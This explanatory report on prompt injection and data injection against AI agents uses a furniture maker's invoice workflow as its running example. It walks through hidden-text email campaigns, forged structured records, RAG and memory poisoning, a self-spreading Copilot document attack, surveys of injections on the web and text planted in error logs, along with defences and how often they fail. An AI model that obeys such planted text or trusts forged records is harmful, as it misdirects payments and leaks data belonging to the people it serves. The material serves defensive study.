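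The email resembled routine internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and included the password. Password protection makes a file harder for security software to inspect, and opening this one would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained a hidden injection aimed at the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent and lead the recipient back to it.

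This attack works even if the assistant has no tools, because it only needs a person to believe the summary. People may trust their own assistant's list of priorities more than a stranger's email. In Barracuda's second example, which is closer to the furniture maker's situation, an invoice email carried hidden text designed to add a false priority task to the assistant's summary, asking for a change to a supplier's payment details. A clerk might see "update Harrow's bank account" among four genuine tasks, with nothing to show that it came from outside.

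Human approval protects less here than it seems to, because the person approving the change has read the misled assistant's summary. Barracuda still recommends human approval for payments and supplier changes. It would help if the clerk checked the original email or, better, phoned Harrow on the number already on file.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its findings are evidence that criminals are trying such attacks, but they don't show how often this happens or whether any assistant complied.

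*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the clearest attempt on an invoice process, which came two weeks later, on 22 October. Sublime Security observed a set of fraudulent invoices for about $88,000 each. The emails impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and appeared to come from a chief executive or co-founder of the company that received them. Most went to financial controllers. The emails contained forged earlier messages to make the request look like part of a longer conversation, and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

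Besides the content meant for the person, the email contained hidden text meant to make an email-reading agent forward the message and its PDF to an address at the company's own accounts-payable department. The attacker seems to have researched each target and guessed the address.

The hidden request asked the agent only to forward an invoice to accounts payable, not to pay anything or change a record. A financial controller's assistant might do this several times a day, so a rule that blocks unusual actions might let it through. A rule against sending data outside the company would also miss it, because the address was internal.

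In the furniture maker's case, though, forwarding would have put a stranger's invoice in the payables mailbox under the financial controller's name. Microsoft advises having employees forward invoices to its payables agent, but this relies on a person checking each one first. If an agent does the forwarding, no one makes that check, and the email still appears to come from a colleague.

Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report the message. None of these outcomes is what the attacker wanted, although a person could still act on a summary that repeats the hidden request. As with PDFs, the results may differ partly because each system's software passed different content to the model.

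Sublime says it caught the campaign with its own product, which examines each email before an agent reads it. At this stage the software still has the message's formatting, so it can tell that a passage was invisible. Checking here also protects every agent that later reads the mailbox. But hidden text isn't always malicious, since newsletters often use it to set the preview line in an inbox. And EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with text that looked like normal business correspondence. Sublime says on its product page that no complete technical solution exists.

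Trent recommends that companies also test their own agents by sending known injections to a test mailbox and checking that the agent does not forward or act on them. The furniture maker would learn more from such a test than from the published model results, because the test would cover the company's own mail software, permissions and tools.

### Whether anyone has lost anything

EchoLeak, the Gemini invitations, Cato's support ticket and the Rovo document are demonstrations by researchers. The Booking.com invoice, Barracuda's phishing emails and Sublime's $88,000 invoices are attempts by criminals, and the tools Proofpoint found are preparations for more attempts. None of these cases includes a named victim or a sum lost because an agent obeyed an injection.

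The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only "a handful" of confirmed victims so far.

Companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise any loss they find, so the shortage of examples is some evidence that losses are rare. But victims have reasons to keep quiet, and many might never know, because copying documents leaves the originals in place. Copilot's answer in the EchoLeak attack didn't mention the email that carried the instructions, and Rovo's chat looked normal after it was attacked.

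A missing $88,000 is easier to notice than a copied document, but harder to attribute to an agent. If one of the October invoices had reached accounts payable and been paid, investigators might have recorded an ordinary invoice fraud, because the forged conversation and the expiring discount would be enough to explain the payment. To find out whether an agent had helped, they would need the original email with its hidden text, which a printout or screenshot doesn't preserve, and a record showing whether the controller or the controller's assistant forwarded it.

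## API responses and forged records

Before the furniture maker's agent drafts a bill for Harrow's invoice, it looks Harrow up in the accounting system through an API. Harrow wrote some of the text in the reply, but a developer might reasonably trust it more than an email because it comes from the company's own database. Outsiders' text can even come back looking like a system's own advice. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes tests in which this happened with an error-monitoring tool.

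### One record with several authors

Harrow's supplier record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Who supplied the value |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | 1047 | The accounting system |
| Date created | 14 March 2025 | The accounting system |
| Approved by | Finance supervisor | The accounting system, from the supervisor's login |
| Payment terms | 30 days | The furniture maker's finance team |
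| Name | Harrow Timber | Harrow |
| Bank account | Ending 4471 | Harrow, and a clerk confirmed it by phone |
| Description | Oak and ash, cut to order | Harrow |

The software sets the field names and Harrow can't change them, but Harrow does control the description. Probably nobody at the furniture maker has checked it, because a description of timber doesn't seem worth checking.

One response is to distrust the whole record. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) treats everything a tool returns as untrusted when testing defences that check an agent's tool calls. That is a cautious assumption for a test, but an agent can't pay suppliers without relying on its own records of them. It needs to rely on the payment terms in a record without giving the description the same authority.

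### Instructions, trusted data and untrusted data

Choi and colleagues turn this distinction into a formal definition. They write a call to the model as LLM(I, D), where I stands for the instructions and D for the agent data. They then divide D into two parts:

- D_T is trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic. Harrow's supplier number is an example.
- D_U is untrusted data, which an attacker can control directly or indirectly. Harrow's description is an example.

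The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted data. Choi and colleagues write the result as D_U ‖ D_A. In instruction injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In data injection, it produces almost the same output as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

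The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker has only put text into an untrusted field. The right-hand sides describe two ways the model can misread that text. The data injection has worked if text in Harrow's description leads the agent to schedule the payment as though the finance team had entered ten days.

This definition doesn't cover every lie a model might believe. If Harrow bills for timber it never delivered, the bill is false, but the agent correctly reads the amount as Harrow's claim. Choi and colleagues exclude CVs with invented experience for the same reason. Liu and Ming's PDF tests were data injection only in a looser sense, because the models read the false text as part of the document rather than as a trusted system's record.

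Choi and colleagues place an email's sender field in D_T, the trusted data, because the email service fills it in. But senders choose their own display names, so a company should trust only the sender address, and only if the service has verified it.

### Why a parser and a model can read the same record differently

Accounting systems often send records as JSON, a text format that uses punctuation to separate field names from values and one record from the next. The sending software encodes any punctuation inside a value that could be mistaken for this structure, and the receiving program's parser applies the same rules in reverse. So whatever Harrow types in its description, the parser returns it as a single description, and the payment terms remain thirty days.

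The agent's software then gives the record to the model as text. The model infers where each field ends from what it has learned from many example records, rather than by running a parser. It is usually right, but an outsider's text can mislead it.

A forged boundary doesn't have to imitate the real one exactly. Choi and colleagues found that models often accepted false boundaries that a parser would have treated as ordinary text. SQL injection requires more precision from the attacker, because the database recognises only certain characters as structure and a programmer can encode those. There is no equivalent short list of characters to encode for a model.

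Boundaries also separate the results of different tools. If an attacker can imitate a boundary, the model may act as if the agent has already called a tool and received an answer. At the furniture maker, the agent could proceed as if it had checked Harrow's bank details when it had not.

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the agent lays out its data. They recovered the layout for every product they attacked, including some that run only on the vendor's servers. A private system built for one company would be harder to study, but many companies use the same commercial agents, which an attacker can also buy.

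### Six models without an agent around them

The researchers first tested models on simple questions about structured data, such as who sent an email or how many events were in a calendar. Of their 157 test cases, 112 used JSON, mostly anonymised data from Google and GitHub services. The other 45 used the simplified page text that a web-browsing agent gives its model. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

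| Model | Correct without an attack, JSON | Attack success, JSON | Correct without an attack, web pages | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
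| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 97.8% | 93.3% |

On JSON, the most and least vulnerable models were only 12 percentage points apart, a much smaller gap than on web pages, and GPT-5.2 was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The web rates may be high partly because web agents don't encode the punctuation in page text, so a forged entry can match the real structure exactly. JSON software does encode it, but the attacks still succeeded at least 31 percent of the time.

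All six models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

### Defences that look for the wrong thing

Choi and colleagues then tested whole agents using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks involving email, files, chat, banking and travel. They kept its 935 instruction injections and wrote 108 data injections. Every agent ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already trained to resist injected commands.

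With no further defence, instruction injection succeeded 0.2 percent of the time and data injection 49.1 percent. After the researchers added seven kinds of published defence, instruction injection succeeded between 0.0 and 0.7 percent of the time and data injection up to 50.0 percent.

That highest rate came from the agent with an input filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. The filter detected none of the 108 data injections, and one more attack succeeded than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The filter caught 326 of 935 injected commands, or 35 percent. The command attacks failed mainly because the model ignored them.

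Forged records contain no commands for a filter to find, so Choi and colleagues suggest training filters on such records as well. That might help, but a forwarded email contains the sender, date and subject of an earlier message, so it looks a lot like one email record inside another. A filter that flagged this pattern could also flag many of the furniture maker's legitimate emails.

Checking the agent's actions afterwards didn't work much better. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck uses a model to check whether each action fits the user's request. It let through 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14 and gave unrelated reasons for the rest, which could mislead the reviewer.

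The actions usually matched the request. The clerk wants Harrow paid, and the agent proposes a payment to Harrow. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly points out that tool calls can send sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go even when every call matches the user's intent. A check on intent therefore has to be combined with rules about where the data in each call came from.

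The 0.7 and 50.0 percent figures are not a fair comparison of the two kinds of attack. The instruction injections came from an existing public set, and developers have had time to train against attacks like them. The data injections were new, and the people who wrote them knew the format they were imitating. Instruction injections can still succeed when attackers adapt. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) compiles results for six detection systems with reported bypass rates below 12 percent. Adaptive attackers bypassed them 78 to 93 percent of the time.

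The results therefore show that protection against known commands doesn't carry over to forged records, though commands may still be a problem too. They provide little evidence about payments, since only 9 of the 108 data injections were in banking tasks, while 55 were in office tasks such as email and calendars.

### Making a record harder to forge

Some defences reduced data injection. In one, the software adds a random tag to each field name before the model reads the record, and tells the model to trust only fields with the right tag. An outsider who wrote text in the record beforehand can't know the tag. In the tests on models alone, this cut the attack success rate on JSON from 31–43 percent to at most 3 percent.

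The tags were less effective in the agent tests, where data injection still succeeded 28.7 percent of the time. The attacks that still worked added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent totaling a supplier's transactions may include a false one even though it lacks the tag. The agent completed 83.3 percent of its ordinary tasks with the tags, compared with 86.5 percent without them. On web pages, the tags also have to stay secret. In tests that assumed the attacker had guessed the right tag, the attack success rate returned to between 60 and 100 percent.

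Another option is to strip anything resembling structural punctuation from the fields outsiders can write. This reduced the attacks' success rate on JSON to at most 3 percent, but the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell to around 70 percent because the stripping damaged web addresses and file paths they needed to read. An invoice agent could have the same trouble with part numbers and dates.

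Only an architecture that strictly tracks where data came from stopped all 108 attacks, and its agent completed just 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks.

### Products affected and what the vendors said

Choi and colleagues demonstrated data injection on three types of product. The first was web-browsing agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In one case, a user asked the agent to summarize the reviews on a shopping page, and a fake review led it to mistake the purchase button for a harmless one and click it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it gives the items on a page random identifiers.

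The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were also vulnerable. In one test, they mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer. In another, they accepted a false record of a code review and merged malicious code.

The demonstrations on email assistants are closest to the furniture maker's situation. When a user asked ChatGPT or Claude who had sent a message, the assistant named a third person the attacker had chosen. An invoice agent with the same weakness could attribute a supplier's email to the finance director.

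Human approval didn't reliably help. The coding agents asked permission before running a command, but they based their explanation to the user on the forged record. One request described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. A clerk approving Harrow's payment could face the same problem if the agent writes the summary on the approval screen. Ordinary software should fill in the payment terms on that screen directly from the database.

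The researchers reported the problems to all four vendors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser hadn't responded by the time the paper appeared in July 2026. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post from the same month, Choi reported that the shopping attack on Claude in Chrome still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, then among the newest models. An article with the same title by FPT IS, a Vietnamese technology company, dates the team's reports to the vendors to January and quotes Choi as telling The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

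A vendor could have fixed its product without telling the researchers, and Anthropic has since released newer models. FPT IS found no reports of criminals using the technique.

### The case for separating trusted from untrusted data

Most defences try to keep instructions apart from data. Choi and colleagues argue that agents should also keep trusted data apart from untrusted data. Their experiments support this well, because an agent that almost never obeyed the benchmark's commands was still deceived by about half of the forged records.

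Parsing a database record already provides part of the separation, because it identifies which value is the payment terms and which is the description. The agent loses this distinction only when its software turns the record into text. A program can keep the parsed values and use them to check what the model proposes.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) built a defence like this in *SPILLWAY*. Their software collects email addresses, account numbers and similar values from the appropriate fields before the model reads anything. When the agent proposes a payment or a message, the software checks the destination. It normally allows the action if the user named that destination, or if a tool returned it in one of those fields and it doesn't also appear in free text. An account number that an attacker types into a description fails this check, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

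In tests with three models and four sets of AgentDojo tasks, the standard attack, which used injected commands, never redirected an action to the attacker's target. The check should also stop a forged account number, because it relies on the parsed fields rather than the model's interpretation of them.

It wouldn't stop the early payment to Harrow, though. The money would go to the right account twenty days early, and Lim and colleagues guarantee only that the account is correct. The furniture maker would need a similar check on the payment date, using the terms stored in the database.

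A strict check also blocks some legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to send a report to an address in some meeting notes, the software initially refuses because the address is in free text. Lim and colleagues use fixed rules and a second model to let such requests through, so a model still makes some of the decisions.

A more serious problem is that a field can contain the wrong person's data. Microsoft's payables agent fills in new supplier records from invoices. If the copied details include a bank account, an attacker's account number would arrive in the proper field, and a parser would read it without error. Lim and colleagues' threat model excludes a related case, in which a tool's provider puts attacker-chosen values into such fields.

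Even the genuine bank account number is untrusted data under Choi and colleagues' definition, because Harrow supplied it. They say an agent shouldn't rely on such data for sensitive decisions without validation, which here is the clerk's phone call. A company therefore needs to record who supplied each important value and whether anyone has confirmed it. If Harrow later changes its account through a supplier website, the new number should count as unconfirmed until someone calls again.

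This is practical for the few fields that control a payment, but much harder for free text, which an agent often has to interpret to do its job. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write complete rules for how an agent may use each piece of data.

### Tool descriptions

An agent also reads each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs to decide which tool to call. According to *SPA* (2026), a malicious description can influence that choice before the agent has seen any tool's output.

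A malicious tool description is a different problem from a forged record. Choi and colleagues place tool descriptions in the system prompt, which is part of I, the instructions. A malicious description therefore doesn't need to make the model mistake data for instructions, because the developer has already put it among the instructions. Filtering invoices or tagging database fields won't help, since the description comes through neither.

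The attacker also needs more access, as in Microsoft's example of a developer who altered the description of a bank-checking tool. Maloyan and Namiot therefore treat tool publishers as more capable attackers than people who can only write content. They also describe tools whose behaviour changes after a user has approved them, so reading the description only at installation isn't enough. One proposal they cite would give each tool a cryptographic identity and versions that nobody can alter. The furniture maker could then approve one version of its bank-checking tool, and the agent would refuse any other until someone had reviewed it.

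## Retrieved documents, web pages and stored memory

The furniture maker's agent searches the company's shared documents for the payment policy to find out when Harrow should be paid, and works from the few passages the search returns. An injected email can usually mislead an agent only once, but a search can return an injected passage from the shared documents whenever an agent asks a similar question.

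### How a search can lose the author and date

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first splits each document into passages, because whole documents would take up too much of the context. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the similarity score as:

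S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, the functions f_Q and f_T produce their embeddings, and Sim measures how close the embeddings are. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten, to the context along with the question. Many systems also search for matching keywords and combine the two rankings.

This formula ignores who wrote the passage and when. Suppose the shared folder contains a ten-page document marked "Draft for discussion, 2023" on its first page, and page six says that the company pays timber suppliers within ten days. After the software splits the document, the passage from page six no longer includes the draft warning, and it may score higher than the current policy, which says thirty days. A developer can attach the title and date to every passage, but a date from the file's properties is only as reliable as the person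 who made the file.

Access rights can also get lost when files are indexed, because the folder's permissions apply to the files and not to the index's copy of their text. Unless the software also copies the permissions and checks them at each search, an employee could get answers from a file they can't open. Even an index with correct permissions records only who may read a passage. To judge whether the passage is trustworthy, the agent would need to know who could have written it. The EchoLeak attack worked even though Microsoft's Copilot respected the employee's reading rights.

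An outsider may not need access to a company's document folder to plant instructions in its knowledge base. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that product reviews and support tickets often feed these knowledge bases, and that models tend to trust retrieved text because the company's own system supplied it. A filter that checks only what the user types will miss the planted passage.

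### A planted passage has to be found before it can mislead

According to Zou and colleagues, an attack on a document store succeeds only if the search returns the planted passage and the passage then leads the model to give the attacker's answer. If the search returns the passage with probability *r*, and the passage, once in the context, produces the attacker's answer with probability *g*, the attack succeeds with probability *r* × *g*.

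Many published tests measure only *g*. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) observes that researchers have usually put the injected text straight into the context, which assumes that *r* is 1. When the paper tested an earlier attack on email assistants under more realistic conditions, the search almost never returned the planted email. The paper also shows that attackers can overcome this obstacle, so a company shouldn't rely on it for protection.

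PoisonedRAG was the first attack designed to meet both conditions by planting false information. Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to a store of about 2.7 million, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions. The attacker couldn't read the store, query the model or inspect the search software, but did know the exact question. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old.

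That success rate depends heavily on what else is in the store. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. PoisonedRAG worked on 62 percent of questions from the same collection, but only 11 percent after the researchers added more passages containing the correct answers. The planted passages then had more competition in the search, and the model had more correct evidence to weigh against any planted passages the search retrieved. A newer attack's success rate fell less, from 88 to 50 percent.

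A planted passage may face less competition than this in a company's own documents. An encyclopedia might state a well-known fact on dozens of pages, whereas the furniture maker may have only one passage about payment terms for timber. Adding copies of the policy might make a planted passage less likely to succeed, but the finance team would have to update every copy when the policy changed, and any they missed would cause the same trouble as the 2023 draft.

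*POISONCRAFT* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG becomes much less effective when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. An invoice agent may send nearly the same query for every bill, which would make its queries easier to guess than the questions people ask a chatbot, which they phrase in many ways.

### How easily current search software returns planted documents

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the first condition separately in November, in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used 623 test questions and two collections, one of 5,183 scientific documents and the other of 3,633 documents on nutrition and health. For each question, they added five documents written to resemble it, which made up 0.10 to 0.14 percent of the collection.

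With a small, widely available embedding model, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for every question in the scientific collection and for 98.8 percent in the other. When only one document was planted, a search that combined keywords with a simpler measure of meaning placed it in the top ten for every question in the scientific collection and for 89 percent in the other.

The attacker didn't need to know the whole question either. Sung and colleagues took 162 of the longer scientific questions and gave the attacker two random words from each, about a fifth of the words that mattered. The combined search then returned a planted document 39.5 percent of the time, and 89.5 percent of the time when the attacker had four words.

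Planted documents didn't always displace the real ones. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question in the scientific collection, the combined search still found genuine evidence for 55 percent of questions, down from 66 percent. For all of those questions, the model would have had both kinds of document in its context. Sung and colleagues didn't ask a model to answer the questions, so their figures estimate *r* but not *g*.

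They also tested a filter that rejects documents resembling the question too closely. At its loosest setting, it blocked all the planted documents that contained the full question. This result is less impressive because the researchers knew exactly what kind of document to reject. Stricter settings could remove much genuine evidence, since a document that answers a question often uses the same words.

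Zhang and colleagues found that defences designed to detect planted passages had almost no effect on most attacks. Methods that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked better but gave only partial protection.

### Planted commands and planted falsehoods

Instruction injection and data injection can both work through a document store. A document planted in the furniture maker's folder could contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to pay Harrow first, or a false statement that the finance team has agreed to pay Harrow within ten days.

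In Zhang and colleagues' tests, planted commands worked better than planted falsehoods on the ordinary collections. When the attacker could inspect the search software, commands produced the attacker's answer for 97 percent of questions in one collection, against 64 percent for PoisonedRAG's false passages. After the researchers added more correct passages, the rates fell to 14 and 15 percent.

Commands may no longer have this advantage. Developers have since trained models to resist them, and the agent that Choi and colleagues tested was far more vulnerable to forged records than to commands. Zou and colleagues also noted in 2024 that commands are easier for a filter to detect. A false sentence about payment terms looks like a true one, so the company has to check it against a trusted source.

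### One document can affect many users

A planted passage can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, and it stays in the store until someone removes it. Suppose the furniture maker's agent retrieves such a passage for 50 invoices a week and is misled once in every 200 retrievals. Even at that low rate, it would make about one wrong payment a month. The attacker would not have to send another email, and the latest invoice might look normal when staff investigated.

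*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, notes that each extra search gives an agent another chance to encounter injected text. It also says this text can cause a wrong answer, change the agent's plan, or lead it to call a tool the user never wanted. The survey cites a 90 percent success rate for attacks with five planted documents, but the later results show that such a rate depends heavily on the document store.

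Removing an injected instruction from its original source doesn't necessarily remove it from stored copies. Khodayari and colleagues reported that about a third of the injections they had found in the main HTML of web pages were gone when they reloaded the pages in January 2026. A company that had saved those pages earlier could still have the old text in its index. It would need to record where each passage came from and periodically check whether the source had changed.

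### An agent's saved notes

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, such as a user's preferences or facts about a supplier. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent reads hidden text on a web page and saves it as a fact. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the note during an unrelated task and treats it as true.

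The note can make the original text look more reliable than it was. If Harrow's website says that the furniture maker pays it within ten days, a careful agent might recognise this as the supplier's claim. But if the agent writes "Harrow: pay within 10 days" in its notes, the next task starts with a statement in the agent's own words and no sign that it came from Harrow, so what Choi and colleagues call untrusted data now looks like trusted data.

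Agents also summarise their own work during long tasks. When the context fills up, the surrounding software replaces the earlier material with a summary, and the model continues from there. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a December 2026 post by the AI consultancy Convective, points out that usually nobody reads this summary. It recommends treating summaries and memory files as untrusted, letting them carry facts but never rules, and reloading the agent's real instructions from their original source.

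This advice should help against commands that get into a summary. It helps less against false facts, since "pay within 10 days" could be mistaken for a fact about Harrow. For anything that affects a payment, the agent should look up the value in the supplier record again instead of using its notes. If a note is necessary, it should include the source and date so that a person or another program can check it.

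### The Word documents that passed on their instructions

A planted instruction can also spread through the documents an assistant writes. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on Måløy's blog, En Klype Salt.

In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The analysis contains hidden instructions. The employee gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report, and Copilot changes some of the company's figures and copies the instructions into the report. When a colleague uses that report to write another, the same thing can happen, even if the original analysis is no longer available.

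The model can read the instructions even though the employee can't see them. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes the text's colour and size before passing it to Copilot. The new report also has a colleague's name on it, so a rule against trusting documents from outside the company wouldn't catch it.

Måløy calls this a worm, a term for malicious code that copies itself from one computer to another. The comparison is reasonable, but this worm needs people to help it spread. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* notes that nobody has shown that just opening an infected document does anything. A person has to use it as a source with Copilot, or Microsoft's Work IQ feature has to select it automatically as relevant. If a person attaches the file, the attacker doesn't need a search to select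 it. With automatic selection, the attacker does, but the user may not know which documents Copilot used.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and says Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing mode released in April stopped the original attack, but Måløy got a different version to work within days. In July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and a day later Måløy reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6.

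Måløy published on 28 July, after 144 days, without revealing the wording of the instructions. The attack still worked then with all of Microsoft's fixes in place, though Microsoft may have improved the product since. The post describes a demonstration rather than an attack on a real company and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how far the instructions would spread in an ordinary office.

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted when using Copilot, and to review both the source documents and the results carefully. Reviewing the results could reveal a changed figure, but a person reading a source document normally wouldn't notice the hidden text. If a company discovered an infected document, it would have to find every later document that Copilot had based on it, which would be very hard unless the software had recorded each document's sources.

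### What people plant on public web pages

An agent can also retrieve pages from the live web, for example to check a new supplier's address. Three recent studies searched the web for injected instructions, with very different samples:

| Study | Where it looked | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages | The change in malicious cases, with no total published |
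| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, plus results from two internet-scanning services | 15,387 confirmed injections |
| Unit 42 | The company's own security data | Twelve described cases and the share of each type, with no total published |

In April 2026, Google reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had risen by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless because they came from articles about prompt injection.

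The 32 percent increase is hard to interpret without the number of cases, since it could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to keep AI agents away, along with a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious cases seemed to come from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, and few of these people used the more advanced methods researchers have published.

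Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl part of their sample, or about one page in 124,000. They searched for a list of known English phrases, so they would have missed injections with unusual wording or in other languages.

Website operators had added 81 percent of these injections to their own sites. Another 18 percent were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and just under 2 percent were in users' comments and similar posts. Across the full sample, more than half of the injections were meant to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Thousands of others were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Attempts to steal data or run commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents,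 which may have access to customer records and internal systems.

When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise web pages, the models obeyed fewer injections if they received a page's code as well as its text. However, some of this apparent resistance was failure to complete the task. The models failed to produce a usable summary in 20 percent of runs with the page's HTML and 26 percent with the full server response, because these inputs were often too long for them. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

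Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026. Its *Fooling AI Agents* argues that attackers are "actively" using web injections as weapons. The main example is a scam advertisement for military glasses, on a page with 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertising checker.

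Unit 42's figures may also overstate the threat. Attempts to destroy data were 14.2 percent of the intents it recorded, but it rates severity by the action requested, regardless of whether the attempt is likely to work. One of its "critical" cases was a single line on a website with an instruction for an AI to delete its database. Google found similar text and considered it unlikely to succeed. The two companies largely agree on what injected text is on the web, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to the attackers' intentions.

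The samples differ considerably. Visible text made up 37.8 percent of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, but Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of their 15,387 injections were visible on the page. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages cover, so they can't be used to estimate how common any type of injection is across the web.

Forcepoint also searched for injections in the spring and found some aimed at payments, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. However, many website owners may have copied a well-known phrase, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates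 accounted for 95 percent of the injections they found.

### Why public pages say little about private stores

There is no good reason to assume that private document stores contain injections at the same rate as the web. If they did, at one document in 124,000, a company with 10,000 documents would have about an 8 percent chance of having at least one injection.

Many people who plant instructions on their own websites want to confuse or deter the software that copies their pages. Nobody has that reason to plant them in the furniture maker's policy folder, so the most common injections on the web are probably rare there. But someone who wants to defraud the company has a much better reason to plant instructions in its supplier portal than on a public page. That person might need only one document, and could write it in ordinary business language that a search for known phrases would miss.

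The web studies can't show which effect is larger. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, where customer-support agents often work. Murray's collection of CVs and papers with hidden instructions is closer to the documents a company receives, but Murray found these files by searching for such instructions, so the collection doesn't show how common hidden instructions are.

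A company can examine its own store directly. The furniture maker could start by counting how often the agent's searches return passages from sources that contain outsiders' text, such as saved emails, ticket attachments and files from the supplier portal. If the agent never needs those files to answer questions about payment policy, the company can put them in a separate index and exclude it from searches on that topic.

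## Logs and error messages

If the accounting system rejects Harrow's invoice, some of the invoice's text can stay in the error log, where an agent that investigates faults may read it days later.

### From a rejected invoice to a support agent

Software keeps logs so that staff can later work out what went wrong, and an error message is more useful if it includes the input that caused the error. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a failed login usually leaves the attempted user name in the log, and a request for a missing web page may leave the address. A failed upload can also leave an odd file name. An outsider can therefore put text in the logs without access to the logging system, because the company's own software copies it there.

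Suppose Harrow's invoice has a sentence where the accounting system expects a six-digit purchase-order number. The system logs the time, the name of the component that failed, an error code and the rejected value, which is the only part Harrow wrote. Nobody looks at the entry that day.

A week later, Harrow phones to ask about its payment. A clerk asks the company's IT support agent why the invoice failed, and the agent searches the log for errors from that date. The agent's context now contains the sentence in which Harrow claims that the usual fix is to turn off purchase-order checks for this supplier. The support agent can change the accounting system's settings because its job is to repair faults. The invoice agent cannot, so rejecting the invoice has exposed an agent that can do more damage to Harrow's sentence.

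An input filter could cause the same problem. If it blocks an invoice and logs the suspicious passage as the reason, any agent that reads the log receives the passage anyway.

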